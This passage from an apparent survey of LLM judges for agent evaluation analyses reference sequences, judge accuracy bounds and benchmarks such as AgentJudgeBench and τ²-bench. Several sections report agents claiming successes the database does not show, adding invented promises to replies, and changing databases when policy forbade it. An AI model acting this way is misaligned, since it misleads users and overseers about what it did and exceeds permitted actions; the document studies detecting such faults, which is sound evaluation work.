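Evidence from later in a run can also help a judge. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) finds that models acting as judges can recognize useful actions that they overlook when choosing the next action themselves. A judge that sees the whole run can see how an early step contributed to the goal, though it may also just learn whether the task succeeded.

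A judge can gather evidence too. *AJ-Bench* restores the files, database or desktop as the agent left them and lets the judge inspect them with tools. For search tasks, the judge can look things up on the web. Across 516 runs, gathering evidence this way raised the average F1 score by 0.13, to 0.72. F1 combines the share of passed runs that are correct with the share of correct runs that the judge passes. A perfect score is 1.

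The judge still has to find the relevant evidence in a long run. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested this with recordings of people using desktop software. Half of the recordings were longer than about 120 steps. Annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions and recorded themselves following each one. Swapping the instructions then turned a competent recording into a failure, because the person had done a different task from the one now specified. In one 115-step recording, the instruction asks for a logo with a triangle, but the person draws a pentagon, then colours and exports it correctly.

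The best judge, GPT-5.5 with tools for searching the recording, reached a balanced accuracy of 80.9% on the harder part of the benchmark, compared with 68.6% without the tools. Tools lowered Qwen 3.6 27B's balanced accuracy from 77.6% to 70.4%. Judges also erred in opposite directions. Without tools, GPT-5.5 passed only 56.4% of the correct recordings and rejected 80.7% of the incorrect ones, while Qwen 3.6 35B passed 95.2% and rejected 43.9%.

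### Faulty runs and their clean twins

A judge that rejects many faulty runs may simply reject many runs. Mohammadi separates the two by comparing each faulty run with its clean twin, the correct run it was copied from. The measure is paired discrimination:

$$\Delta = \text{share of faulty runs flagged} - \text{share of their clean twins flagged}$$

This fits the re-solving model. For pass-or-fail verdicts on such pairs, the AUC is $(1+\Delta)/2$, where $\Delta$ equals $c - \rho$ in Chen and colleagues' terms. A $\Delta$ of 0 means the judge can't tell a faulty run from its twin, however many faults it flags.

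The test set contains 400 runs from the simulated support desk, 100 of them clean and 50 with each of six faults. Mohammadi gave Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small model, the desk's written procedure and used it as a judge in two ways. In the first, it received only the request and the final reply, and was told not to report a fault just because it couldn't see the steps. In the second, it received the whole run and had to check each step.

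| Fault | Does the reply change? | Faulty runs flagged, reply only | $\Delta$, reply only | $\Delta$, checking each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the refund policy | No | 34% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | No | 34% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Refunds without the eligibility check | No | 74% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Refunds the wrong amount | No | 76% | 0 | 1.00 |
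| Stops before finishing the task | Yes | 100% | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | 0.16 | 0.18 |

The reply-only judge can't tell a run with a wrong refund from its clean twin, because both have the same request and the same reply. Its recall for wrong refunds, meaning the share of those faulty runs that it flagged, was still 76%, which on its own would make it look fairly good at catching them. Recall was high because the judge tended to flag replies that announced a refund. It flagged 23 of the 34 clean runs that ended in such a reply, and none of the 50 in which the agent correctly refused because the item was non-refundable, the deadline had passed or the order belonged to someone else. Wrong refunds can only occur where a refund is due, so the judge flagged them often too.

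Mohammadi repeated the test two months later with a newer version of the software that runs the model. Recall on the first four faults fell to between 20% and 26%, a drop of 54 points for one of them, while $\Delta$ stayed at 0.

Grouping faults by severity doesn't solve the problem, because it makes the reply-only judge look sensitive to serious faults. The judge flagged 84% of the faults that led to a wrong outcome and 45% of those that didn't. Subtracting the flag rates on the clean twins leaves 39 and 5 percentage points, and both come entirely from the two faults that change the reply.

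The step-checking judge separated all the faults in the first four rows from their twins. Both its instructions and its access to every step contributed to this. When Mohammadi showed the same model every step but asked it to judge only the reply, $\Delta$ on those four faults was 0.69. The model still caught every refund that was wrong or unchecked, but it flagged only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order twice and never read the policy.

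Both versions had difficulty detecting invented promises. The program added one of four sentences to the reply, such as a claim that the agent had also cancelled a subscription. The step-checking judge flagged an apology that promised a voucher in all 8 runs, but it flagged the other three sentences in only 1 of 42 runs. It compared the steps with the procedure and mostly didn't compare the reply with the steps. This gap is serious because agents on τ²-bench also claim successes that the database doesn't show. Taking a majority of three votes from the same model didn't help. It missed 42 of the 50 invented promises, and in 32 of those 42 cases none of the three votes had flagged the run.

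The results on the other faults are near-perfect partly because those faults are simple. Each one breaks a single step of a fixed script, and the judge is given the procedure, so it needs neither a reference sequence nor much problem-solving. Mohammadi also ran Qwen2.5-14B as the agent on 60 tasks. A rule-based checker, which can't detect every kind of fault, found 13 faulty runs. The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of them, along with 4 of the 47 runs the checker had passed. In all 7 runs it missed, the agent had looked up the order, stopped, and told the customer something that sounded like a resolution. The agent and the judge were the same model, so shared errors may explain some of these misses.

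## What it means to call the with-reference setting an upper bound

In each of the seven faulty runs that Mohammadi's step-checking judge missed, the agent looked up the order and then stopped. A reference sequence would have listed the calls that should have followed, so a judge comparing the run with it would have had a good chance of detecting that they were missing. A reference could therefore raise a judge's accuracy, but whether accuracy with the reference is the best the judge could reach depends on which of three limits "upper bound" refers to.

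The ideal upper bound is the accuracy of a judge that makes the best possible use of everything in its prompt. No actual judge with the same prompt can be expected to beat it, but nobody can measure it directly. The empirical upper bound is the accuracy an actual judge reaches with the reference. Researchers can measure this, but the same judge could do better without the reference. Errors in the labels used to grade the judge also limit its score. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a judge that never makes a mistake will score only 95%.

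### Free information can't hurt an ideal judge

The ideal upper bound rests on a theorem from decision theory that free information never lowers the expected result of someone who makes the best use of it. I. J. Good gave a short proof in 1967, and the statistician David Blackwell had proved a more general result in the early 1950s. The theorem holds for a judge because a judge that has the reference can always ignore it and give the verdict it would have given anyway, so its best strategy with the reference must be at least as good as its best strategy without it.

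In symbols, let $X$ be everything in the prompt except the reference, $R$ the reference, and $Y$ the label, which is 1 for a correct run and 0 for an incorrect one. An ideal judge gives the more probable verdict, so its expected accuracy without the reference is

$$V(X) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{v} P(Y=v \mid X)\Big]$$

The probability of a label given $X$ alone is the average of its probabilities given $X$ and each possible reference. An average can't exceed the average of the larger values, so for either verdict $v$,

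$$P(Y=v \mid X) = \mathbb{E}\big[P(Y=v \mid X,R) \mid X\big] \le \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{w} P(Y=w \mid X,R) \,\Big|\, X\Big]$$

This holds for the more probable verdict too, and averaging over $X$ gives $V(X) \le V(X,R)$. The two sides are equal if the reference never changes which verdict is best.

This guarantee applies only to average accuracy, so a reference can still mislead an ideal judge about a particular run. It also requires the judge to have accurate estimates of how reliable the reference is and how often correct runs depart from it. An LLM given expected tool calls in its prompt usually has neither estimate.

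The theorem also doesn't account for the effort of judging. Suppose a judge has the airline's policy and the complete record of the flight change. An ideal judge can work out that the agent skipped the fare check, so the reference adds nothing. An actual judge may overlook the omission, and can therefore gain more from the reference than an ideal judge would. This matters most if judges grade by solving the task again and sometimes get it wrong, as in Chen and colleagues' model.

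### An illustration with 1,000 runs

Suppose, as an invented example, that 600 of 1,000 runs are correct. Without a reference, a judge passes 80% of the correct runs and 30% of the incorrect ones. It therefore gives the right verdict on 480 correct runs and 280 incorrect ones, an accuracy of 0.76. The reference matches 40% of the correct runs and none of the incorrect ones. Suppose also that the judge's verdict and the reference match are independent once we know whether a run is correct, so the judge passes 80% of the correct runs whether or not they match.

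| | Matches, judge would pass | Matches, judge would fail | Differs, judge would pass | Differs, judge would fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct runs | 192 | 48 | 288 | 72 |
| Incorrect runs | 0 | 0 | 120 | 280 |
| Best verdict | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The best verdict in each column is the one that is right more often. Those verdicts are right about 192 + 48 + 288 + 280 = 808 runs, so the ideal accuracy is 0.808. The whole gain comes from the 48 correct runs that the judge would have failed without seeing that they match the reference.

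Now suppose the judge passes only the runs that match. It is right about the 240 matching runs and all 400 incorrect ones, but it fails 360 correct runs that took another route. Its accuracy is 0.64, 12 points lower than without the reference. Both judges have the same information and differ only in how they grade runs that don't match.

Most judges probably fall somewhere between these two. If a judge passes every match, automatically fails a share $a$ of the other runs, and reads the rest as it normally would, its accuracy is

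$$0.808 - 0.168a$$

This drops below 0.76 once $a$ exceeds about 0.29. In this example, the reference does more harm than good if the judge automatically fails more than about 29% of the runs that differ from it.

The 0.808 depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Runs that follow the reference may be the most conventional ones, which a judge would tend to pass anyway. If the judge already passes all 240 of them, the reference adds nothing and the ideal accuracy stays at 0.76. If all 120 correct runs that the judge fails match the reference, the ideal accuracy is 0.88.

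The figure also applies only to the best way of combining one judge's verdicts with one extra signal, so it does not limit other judges. A more capable judge that passes 90% of the correct runs and 15% of the incorrect ones has an accuracy of 0.88 without a reference.

### "Oracle" and "ceiling" in published work

Two papers from 2026 describe a system as a bound when it has the labels themselves, which give it much more than a reference sequence would. *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) tests agents that learn as they work through a stream of tasks. Each result belongs to one of three settings: the method may read no labels, the labels for ten practice tasks in each simulated world, or the label for every task. The paper calls the last setting an "oracle ceiling" and includes it "only to bound what any signal could buy".

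*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) also uses the label itself as its "oracle-reward ceiling", so the ceiling's accuracy is 1 by construction. No judge can exceed this bound, but it doesn't show how accurate a judge could be with one example of a correct run.

In software testing, "oracle" instead means any mechanism that decides whether a program passed. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) uses the word this way for a benchmark's scorer, and points out that an oracle can return a verdict every time without those verdicts being valid. An oracle in this sense may often be wrong.

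A paper can give its judge reference actions without claiming that they set an upper bound. *ALRM* (2026), which tests language models that control a robot, gives its judge the task, the reference sequence and the model's sequence. The reference is an ordinary part of its grading method. The paper uses a judge because an instruction such as moving all objects to a basket can be carried out in many correct orders, and a direct comparison would reject any that differed from the reference.

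Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *From Text to Voice*, ran the same judges with and without the correct tool call, calling the settings "reference-aware" and "reference-free". They use "ceiling" for an agent's score on requests given as text, which they treat as the limit for the same requests in speech. This upper bound is empirical, since an agent could have scored higher on speech than on text, but the bound held in all six of their comparisons. GPT-Realtime-1.5, for example, scored 64.0 on text, 59.2 on speech and 58.8 on an automatic transcript.

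Verma and colleagues don't call their with-reference setting an upper bound either. They use the phrase for smaller matters, such as the most that a more generous rule about extra arguments could change a judge's alignment (0.09 points). They use "ceiling" for the level at which their six judges converge on hard queries without a reference.

Treating accuracy with the reference as a ceiling on what a judge can do requires assuming that the reference is right, that the judge uses it well, and that the labels measure what the reference shows.

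### If the reference is wrong or too specific

Some published references are wrong, and an agent can make the same mistake as the person who wrote the reference. If 10% of the incorrect runs in the illustration also match the reference, the ideal accuracy falls from 0.808 to 0.78. If 20% match, then among the matching runs that the judge would fail on its own, 56 are incorrect and 48 are correct, so a match no longer justifies overruling the judge. The ideal accuracy is then 0.76, the same as without the reference.

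The theorem still holds when the reference is unreliable, because an ideal judge knows how unreliable it is and ignores it when necessary. But the accuracy of a judge that keeps passing every match drops to 0.752. Verma and colleagues' instruction to treat the programmatic scorer as the ground truth encourages this kind of trust.

Even a correct reference can contain details that don't matter. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield et al., 2026) gives an example from DA-Code, a test for data-science agents. The task is to report average purchase prices, and the instructions don't mention rounding. The agent reports one average as 400.75, the reference file has 400.7475035663338, and the benchmark marks the answer wrong. A judge that sees the reference has to recognise that the extra digits are irrelevant, whereas a judge without it would have no reason to object to two decimal places.

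So a correct reference solution isn't enough. The judge also needs to know which details of the reference are requirements, and a list of calls doesn't contain that information.

### If the judge doesn't use what it has

The gap between ideal and actual use can be large. Im recorded 2,160 runs on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench, and human annotators confirmed 11 in which the agent changed the database when the policy forbade it. The main LLM judge passed 10 or 11 of these, depending on what else was in its prompt, and a stronger judge passed 6. A fixed rule that uses one fact from the benchmark's answer key, whether the task calls for any change to the database, caught all 11.

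This shows how much a small part of a reference can help when a program uses it correctly. It doesn't show that the judges would have ignored the same fact, since Im didn't give it to them in this comparison. The rule is also very crude. It would pass an agent that moved the customer to Sunday instead of Saturday, because it checks only whether a change was expected and whether one took place.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) offers more direct evidence on whether judges use extra information. It asked judges to separate successful runs on τ²-bench from failed runs in which the agent claimed success. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an AUC of 0.576 with a plain prompt and 0.632 when also given the benchmark's full task specification. Of two other judges, one gained about 4 points from the specification and the other gained nothing. A simple classifier trained on word patterns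 in the agents' closing messages reached an AUC of about 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen.

Advani's conclusion that the judges have the information they need and fail to use it is slightly too strong. It compares Sonnet's 0.632 with the specification to the 0.640 it reached under a different prompt, which left out the agent's closing message. Compared with the plain prompt, the specification did help Sonnet. But the classifier's result shows that 0.632 was far below the most that could be extracted from these runs, so it would have been wrong to call it an upper bound just because the judge had the specification. The classifier did have the advantage of learning from labelled examples.

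### If the labels measure something else

A fixed scorer can be a much better source of labels than an LLM judge and still limit the score an accurate judge can get. *OpenComputer* (2026), which tests agents that operate desktop software, compared both with human verdicts on 120 tasks. Its hard-coded verifier agreed with the humans on 113 tasks, and the LLM judge agreed with them on 95. If the verifier supplied the labels, a judge that always agreed with the humans would score 94%.

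The limit can be much lower for particular agents. In some τ-bench tasks, the agent should refuse the request and leave the database unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. A judge that correctly failed this agent every time would have a measured accuracy of only 62% on the airline tasks.

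References and labels can also differ on what counts as correct. For example, the flight change that skipped the fare check passes under an end-state label. If the reference helps a judge notice the omission and fail the run, the judge's measured accuracy goes down. Such cases may be common. Advani discusses work by Cao and colleagues, who found procedural violations in 27% to 78% of the runs that τ-bench counted as successes. A judge that failed every run with a violation would have a measured false fail rate of at least 27%.

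Verma and colleagues' judges have to round their verdicts to 0, 0.5 or 1, so even a judge that reproduced the scorer's reasoning exactly couldn't reach 100% alignment on a plan the scorer gives 0.75 for coverage.

### Labels computed from the same reference

The most serious problem arises when the labels come from the same reference the judge is given. The judge can then score well by comparing the agent's actions with that reference, whether or not the comparison measures correctness.

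If a scorer labels each of the same 1,000 runs correct only when it matches the reference, the measured accuracies change but the true ones don't.

| Judge | True accuracy | Accuracy against the matching labels |
|---|---|---|
| Never makes a mistake | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Makes the best use of its own reading and the reference | 0.808 | 0.592 |
| Uses only its own reading | 0.76 | 0.544 |
| Passes only runs that match | 0.64 | 1.00 |

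The least accurate judge scores 1.00 in the right-hand column. Someone who saw only that column would conclude that the reference had raised the judge's accuracy from 0.544 to 1.00, when the reference had actually lowered it from 0.76 to 0.64.

Verma and colleagues' study has a milder version of this problem, because their scorer uses the same expected calls that appear in the with-reference prompt. For most criteria, the scorer gives scores close to those a person would give, so the distortion should be much smaller than in the table. Still, high alignment in the with-reference setting partly shows that the judge can repeat the scorer's comparison.

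They also compared the with-reference judges with a human annotator on 120 hard records, where the annotator had rejected 35 of the scorer's 480 scores. All six judges agreed less with the human than with the scorer, by 6.9 points on average. QwQ-32B fell from 82.9% to 74.3%, while GPT-OSS-120B fell only from 82.2% to 79.4%, which was the highest agreement with the human. Circularity would produce this pattern, but the evidence is weak. Replacing 35 of 480 scores can lower an average by at most 7.3 points, and four of the six judges dropped by more than that, so something else must have differed between the two calculations. The comparison also leaves out judges without the reference, so we can't tell whether the reference caused the gap.

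Advani faced a related problem and tested for it. The labels for false claims of success came partly from phrases in the agents' closing messages, so a classifier trained on those messages might have just relearned the phrases. Removing the 30 most informative words changed its AUC by only 0.001. A classifier that read everything except the closing message had an AUC of 0.924, compared with 0.934 for one that read only that message. On a second benchmark, where the labels came from a database field and the classifier saw only the agent's calls, the AUC was about 0.95.

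For a judge with a reference, the equivalent test uses labels from people who haven't seen the reference. Verma and colleagues' annotator had seen it, so Im's human labels are closer to what the test requires. Im's two annotators independently labelled 120 runs for task correctness, policy compliance and whether the agent was right to change the database, using definitions that don't depend on any scorer's output.

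### Is the setting without a reference a lower bound?

The with-reference setting is an upper bound for an ideal judge because, by the theorem, accuracy without the reference can't exceed accuracy with it. It isn't always one for an actual judge, since two of the six judges in Verma and colleagues' study had lower alignment when they could see the reference.

A judge's accuracy without a reference also depends on the prompt, so it isn't a fixed lower bound. Verma and colleagues originally prompted judges to give full marks unless they found a clear problem. When they changed the default to half marks, average alignment on hard queries rose by 0.4 to 5.6 points, depending on which model had written the plans. A worse prompt could presumably lower it.

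A judge can even be less accurate than a rule that gives every run the same verdict. In Quinn and colleagues' test on 62 runs from τ-bench, most of which had failed, the best judge was right 77.4% of the time, while marking every run as failed would have been right 83.9% of the time. An ideal judge's accuracy can't fall below the share of the more common label, because the judge could always give that label. In the illustration, this floor would be 0.60.

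If every run that matches the reference sequence is correct, the share of matching runs is a lower bound on the agent's success rate. In the illustration, 24% of the runs match and 60% are correct. Hartmann and Koller call this kind of scoring conservative for the same reason. *A Survey on (M)LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2025) likewise notes that agents that operate apps and websites often get higher scores from human reviewers than from sequence matching.

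Verma and colleagues call the judge without a reference "the practical baseline", because most people who use a judge have no reference to give it. This name is better than "lower bound" because it describes how a judge performs in ordinary use without implying that a reference would raise or lower that performance.

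## What happened when six judges were shown the reference sequence

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma and colleagues at ServiceNow, August 2026) measures the gap between this practical baseline and the same judge's performance with a reference. The reference clearly raised two of the six judges' alignment with the programmatic scorer, clearly lowered that of two others, and made almost no difference on average for the remaining two. However, a judge that gave every plan full marks without reading it would have done about as well as several of these judges, which changes what many of the results mean.

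### The tasks and the plans

Verma and colleagues generated 3,808 synthetic tasks from 15 business domains. They used synthetic tasks because they needed a checked reference for each one and could not get that many from companies' private systems. Each task has a request, between 8 and 19 available tools, and a reference sequence of two to five tool calls. On average, the reference uses 3.3 of the 12.9 available tools, so an agent must ignore most of them.

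The tasks follow six patterns of dependency between calls:

| Pattern | How the calls relate | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | One call follows another | 812 |
| Fan-out | One step leads to several separate calls | 399 |
| Fan-in | A later call combines separate results | 1,049 |
| Diamond | The plan splits and then joins again | 501 |
| Optional enrichment | Some calls add useful but optional information | 823 |
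| Loop-like | The plan repeats a step | 224 |

Each request has an easy, a medium and a hard version. The harder versions are vaguer about the tools, argument names or numbers the agent needs, but the reference sequence stays the same. Three language models checked these rewrites on a sample of 198 tasks. All three agreed that the hard version was harder than the medium one for 93.9% of the tasks, but that the medium version was harder than the easy one for only 58.1%. Comparing easy with hard is therefore more informative.

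In the same check, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged that every hard request still called for the tools in its reference sequence, while GPT-5.4 judged that only 77.8% did. If GPT-5.4 was right, more than a fifth of the hard requests no longer fit their reference.

Five models acted as agents and wrote a plan for each request. Four are open-weight (Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.1-8B and SmolLM3-3B), and the fifth is GPT-5.4. The study dropped plans that its software could not parse, which removed about 16% of SmolLM3-3B's output and almost none of GPT-5.4's. SmolLM3-3B therefore looks somewhat better in the results than it would to a user.

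GPT-5.4 was also one of the six judges, along with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini-2.5-Pro, QwQ-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. It isn't entirely clear which model "GPT-5.4" was. A footnote describes it as an internal name for a preview version of GPT-5 on Microsoft's cloud in April 2026, but OpenAI had already released a model called GPT-5.4 in March (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4, its most powerful model for enterprise work*).

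### What the judges had to do

The judge and the scorer both grade each plan on tool selection, argument names, the order of the calls and coverage of the request. If $\ell_r^m$ is the judge's score of 0, 0.5 or 1 for plan $r$ on criterion $m$, and $p_r^m$ is the scorer's, then the judge's alignment over $N$ plans is

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{100}{4N}\sum_{r=1}^{N}\sum_{m=1}^{4}\Big(1-\big|\ell_r^m-p_r^m\big|\Big)$$

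Both prompts push the judge towards high scores by instructing it to start from 1 on every criterion, be conservative, and lower a score only for a clear structural violation.

Neither prompt contains the scorer's formulas, and the judge's instructions don't fully match them. For example, the judge has to decide whether the order of the sequence is logical, while the scorer counts matching positions. Even a judge that follows the with-reference prompt's instruction to trust the scorer has to guess what the scorer would do.

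### Who gained and who lost

The table shows the reference lift in percentage points of alignment, averaged over the plans of the four open-weight models.

| Judge | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | +2.1 | +3.0 | +5.4 | +3.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +1.4 | +2.4 | +5.2 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.8 | −0.3 | +1.8 | +0.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −3.2 | −1.2 | +3.8 | −0.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.9 | −2.6 | +1.0 | −1.5 |
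| Gemini-2.5-Pro | −6.1 | −4.8 | −0.7 | −3.9 |

Adding GPT-5.4's plans brings most of the averages a little closer to zero but doesn't change the order of the judges. For instance, QwQ-32B's lift becomes +2.8 and Gemini's becomes −3.6.

Every judge benefits more from the reference on hard tasks than on easy ones. On easy tasks, four of the six do worse with it, while on hard tasks only Gemini does. The single figure for each judge combines easy and hard tasks, so it would change if the benchmark had a different mix of them.

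The lift also depends on which model wrote the plan. On hard tasks, the average lift across the six judges is 5.5 points for SmolLM3-3B's plans and 4.2 for Llama-3.1-8B's, but 1 point or less for the other three models' plans. The largest gain in the study is 8.4 points, for GPT-OSS-20B judging SmolLM3-3B's plans on hard tasks. The largest loss is 7.7 points, for Gemini judging Qwen3-32B's plans on easy tasks. So the reference tends to help when plans contain many errors and hurt when they contain few.

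Splitting the lift by criterion shows that an average near zero can hide large changes:

| Judge | Tool selection | Argument names | Order | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | +6.5 | −0.1 | +4.9 | +2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +6.6 | −0.2 | +3.5 | +1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +3.2 | −1.7 | −2.1 | +1.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −11.0 | −0.2 | +6.9 | +3.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.9 | +0.2 | −8.4 | +3.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | −0.3 | −0.1 | −16.2 | +1.0 |

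Gemini's and GPT-5.4's losses come almost entirely from grading the order of tools. GPT-OSS-20B became much worse at grading the choice of tools and much better at grading their order, and the two changes nearly cancel out. Every judge improved at grading coverage. The reference did not help the judges grade argument names, probably because both prompts already list the arguments each tool accepts.

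An additional test with references from the wrong tasks suggests that having a reference affected Gemini's judgments more than the reference's content did.

Verma and colleagues also tried Prometheus-2, a model trained to grade other models' output. Its lift was about −2.3 points, and its alignment never exceeded 69%, far below the six general-purpose judges. Training a model to grade text evidently doesn't guarantee that it can grade tool calls.

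### A judge that gives everything full marks

Verma and colleagues note that a judge whose scores had nothing to do with the scorer's would reach an alignment of about 50%. That is roughly right for a judge that picks scores at random, but a lazier judge can do much better. If a judge always answers 1, its alignment on each score is

$$1-|1-p| = p$$

Averaged over all the plans, this is the mean score that the programmatic scorer gave the agent model. The judge can reach that mean, 84.5% for Llama-3.3-70B on hard tasks, without reading anything.

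Here is how the six judges compare with this rule on hard tasks:

| Agent model | Always full marks | Judges without the reference | Judges with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 84.5 | 83.3–84.6 | 82.2–87.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.0 | 81.1–81.7 | 78.1–84.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4 | 75.9–79.0 | 78.7–84.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | 78.4–81.2 | 77.6–81.4 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 65.5 | 69.0–73.3 | 73.4–77.8 |

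Differences of about a point mean little here, because the study's averages change by up to 1.5 points depending on how one weights the six patterns.

Without a reference, no judge does noticeably better than the rule on Llama-3.3-70B's hard plans, and all six do worse on its easy plans, scoring between 94.5% and 95.7% against the rule's 96.1%. With the reference, only QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B match or beat the rule on this model's plans. The other four judges score below it at every level of difficulty.

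On weaker plans, judges without a reference do beat the rule, by an average of 5.1 points on SmolLM3-3B's hard plans and 6.7 points on GPT-5.4's, so they must be detecting some of the problems that the scorer penalises. The lower alignment of 79% on GPT-5.4's plans reflects much more skill than the 84% on Llama-3.3-70B's.

One can correct for this by measuring how much of the gap between the rule and 100% a judge closes. On Llama-3.1-8B's hard plans, that gap is 25.6 points. Without a reference, the average judge closes 2.8 points of it (11%). QwQ-32B closes 9.7 points (38%) with the reference. On Llama-3.3-70B's hard plans, QwQ-32B closes only 19% of the gap with the reference, although its raw alignment is higher there. This measure is rough because even a perfect judge would fall short of 100% after rounding its scores to 0, 0.5 or 1.

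High alignment also says little about whether a judge can tell a good agent from a bad one. *Balanced Accuracy* shows why with pass-or-fail verdicts. Suppose a judge passes a share $t$ of correct runs and a share $f$ of incorrect ones. If the true success rates of two agents differ by $\Delta x$, the judge will report a difference of

$$\Delta y = (t-f)\,\Delta x$$

A judge that passes 80% of correct runs and 60% of incorrect ones would shrink a true gap of 10 points to 2. A judge that passes everything has $t = f = 1$, so it would give SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.3-70B the same pass rate. It would also score 0 on Mohammadi's comparison of faulty runs with their clean counterparts.

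The choice of measure may therefore explain some of the disagreement between studies about whether references help. In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) graded individual arguments and measured AUC, which is 0.5 for a judge that passes everything. They found that a reference written by another model helped every judge they tested.

### The 77–82% ceiling

Verma and colleagues' most prominent claim about judges without a reference is that on hard tasks they all converge to 77–82% alignment, whatever their size. They call this a structural ceiling that more capable judges can't overcome, and say it holds for four of the five agent models.

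Their own results don't fit that description very well. Only the figures for Qwen3-32B and GPT-5.4 lie entirely within the band. Those for Llama-3.3-70B are above it, those for SmolLM3-3B are well below it, and three of the six judges fall below it on Llama-3.1-8B's plans. The judges' averages over the five agent models do fit, ranging from 77.9% to 79.7%, but they combine plans on which the judges score about 70% with plans on which they score about 84%.

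The six judges' alignment scores are close together for any one agent model. This may be because the judges rarely take off marks, which makes them similar to the rule of always giving full marks. Each judge's alignment would then be close to the agent model's own score, and so to the other judges' alignment. The level at which they converge would depend mainly on how good the plans are, so a benchmark with better agents would have a higher "ceiling" even if the judges were no better at judging plans.

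How often the judges agree with each other supports this explanation. Without a reference, two judges give the same score 92.6% of the time on average, but Cohen's kappa is only 0.559. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the agreement expected by chance:

$$P_e = \frac{P_o-\kappa}{1-\kappa} = \frac{0.926-0.559}{1-0.559} \approx 0.83$$

Chance agreement would be this high if each judge gave full marks on about nine scores in ten. With the reference, raw agreement falls to 79.1% and kappa to 0.419. In both settings kappa is about 37 points below raw agreement, close to the average gap of 38.6 points that *Reliability without Validity* found on MT-Bench.

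Verma and colleagues recognise part of this. They attribute the high agreement between judges to the prompt, and they list the prompt's bias towards full marks as one of three explanations for the convergence. Still, they conclude that task difficulty is the main cause.

Judges might be generous even without that instruction. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) asked models to rate chatbot answers one at a time from 1 to 10, with nothing to compare them with. The better answer in each pair nearly always got a high score, often above 8, and the worse answer scored only slightly lower.

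The same rule helps explain another of the study's main findings, that alignment falls about 1.5 times as fast with difficulty when judges have no reference. These are the averages over all the judges and agent models:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges with the reference | 88.9 | 85.8 | 80.9 |
| Judges without the reference | 90.5 | 86.5 | 78.6 |
| Always full marks | 88.9 | 84.6 | 75.5 |

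From easy to hard tasks, alignment falls by about 8 points with the reference and about 12 without it, which gives the ratio of 1.5. The rule's alignment falls by more than 13 points. The rule doesn't use the request, so its alignment falls only because the agents' plans get worse, not because the requests are harder to understand. Worse plans could also explain most of the fall in the judges' alignment without a reference. With the reference, the judges take off more marks, which helps when there are more errors to find. On easy tasks, judges with the reference do no better than the rule on average.

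### A different default

Changing the default from full marks to half marks, still without a reference, tests whether task difficulty alone caused the ceiling. If it did, the change should have made little difference. The first two columns of figures below show the hard-task results for the two defaults, and the last column shows the average of the six judges' results with the reference.

| Agent model | No reference, full marks by default | No reference, half marks by default | With the reference |
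|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 84.3 | 84.7 | 84.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.4 | 82.4 | 82.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 80.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.2 | 81.3 | 81.4 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 70.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 |

The new default raised alignment by 4.1 and 5.6 points for the two weakest open-weight models and by at most 1 point for the others. Verma and colleagues conclude that the ceiling depends on the prompt for weak agents and mostly on task difficulty for capable ones.

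The small changes for stronger agents are weaker evidence than this suggests. The scorer deducted an average of 15.5% of the marks for Llama-3.3-70B's hard plans, but some of that was for harmless differences from the reference, such as an extra argument or a swap of two independent calls. A judge can't work out those deductions by reading the request more carefully, so its limit may come from the scorer as much as from the task.

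The last two columns show that, for all five agent models, changing one default had the same effect on average alignment as showing the judges the reference, to within about 0.1 points. If this is right, telling the judges to be less generous could have produced the same average benefit on hard tasks without a reference. Individual judges could still benefit from the reference, as QwQ-32B did.

But the match is suspiciously close for two experiments that gave the judges different information. It may be a coincidence, or verdicts from the with-reference experiment may have got into the calculation for the new prompt by mistake. Someone should rerun the test before relying on it. A test that combines the half-marks default with the reference would also be useful, since the with-reference prompt still told judges to start from full marks.

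### Format, reasoning and panels

Changing the prompt's format affected most judges more than adding the reference did. Verma and colleagues compared their usual prompt, which defines each criterion and its scores, with a shorter one that asked the judge to assess the plan freely. Both included the reference. When Qwen3-32B judged Llama-3.3-70B's plans, the usual prompt raised alignment by 4.8 to 6.5 points over the shorter one.

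With QwQ-32B judging SmolLM3-3B's plans, the detailed prompt did better than the short one by 3.9 points on easy tasks and 2.4 on medium ones, but the short prompt was better by 0.8 points on hard tasks. Verma and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the judge, the agent model and the difficulty. A simpler explanation may be that the detailed prompt tells the judge to prefer full marks and the short one doesn't. That instruction would help most when nearly all plans are good, as Llama-3.3-70B's are, and least on SmolLM3-3B's hard plans, where the scorer awards only 65.5% of the marks. The results follow this order, but two pairs of models are too few to rule out other causes.

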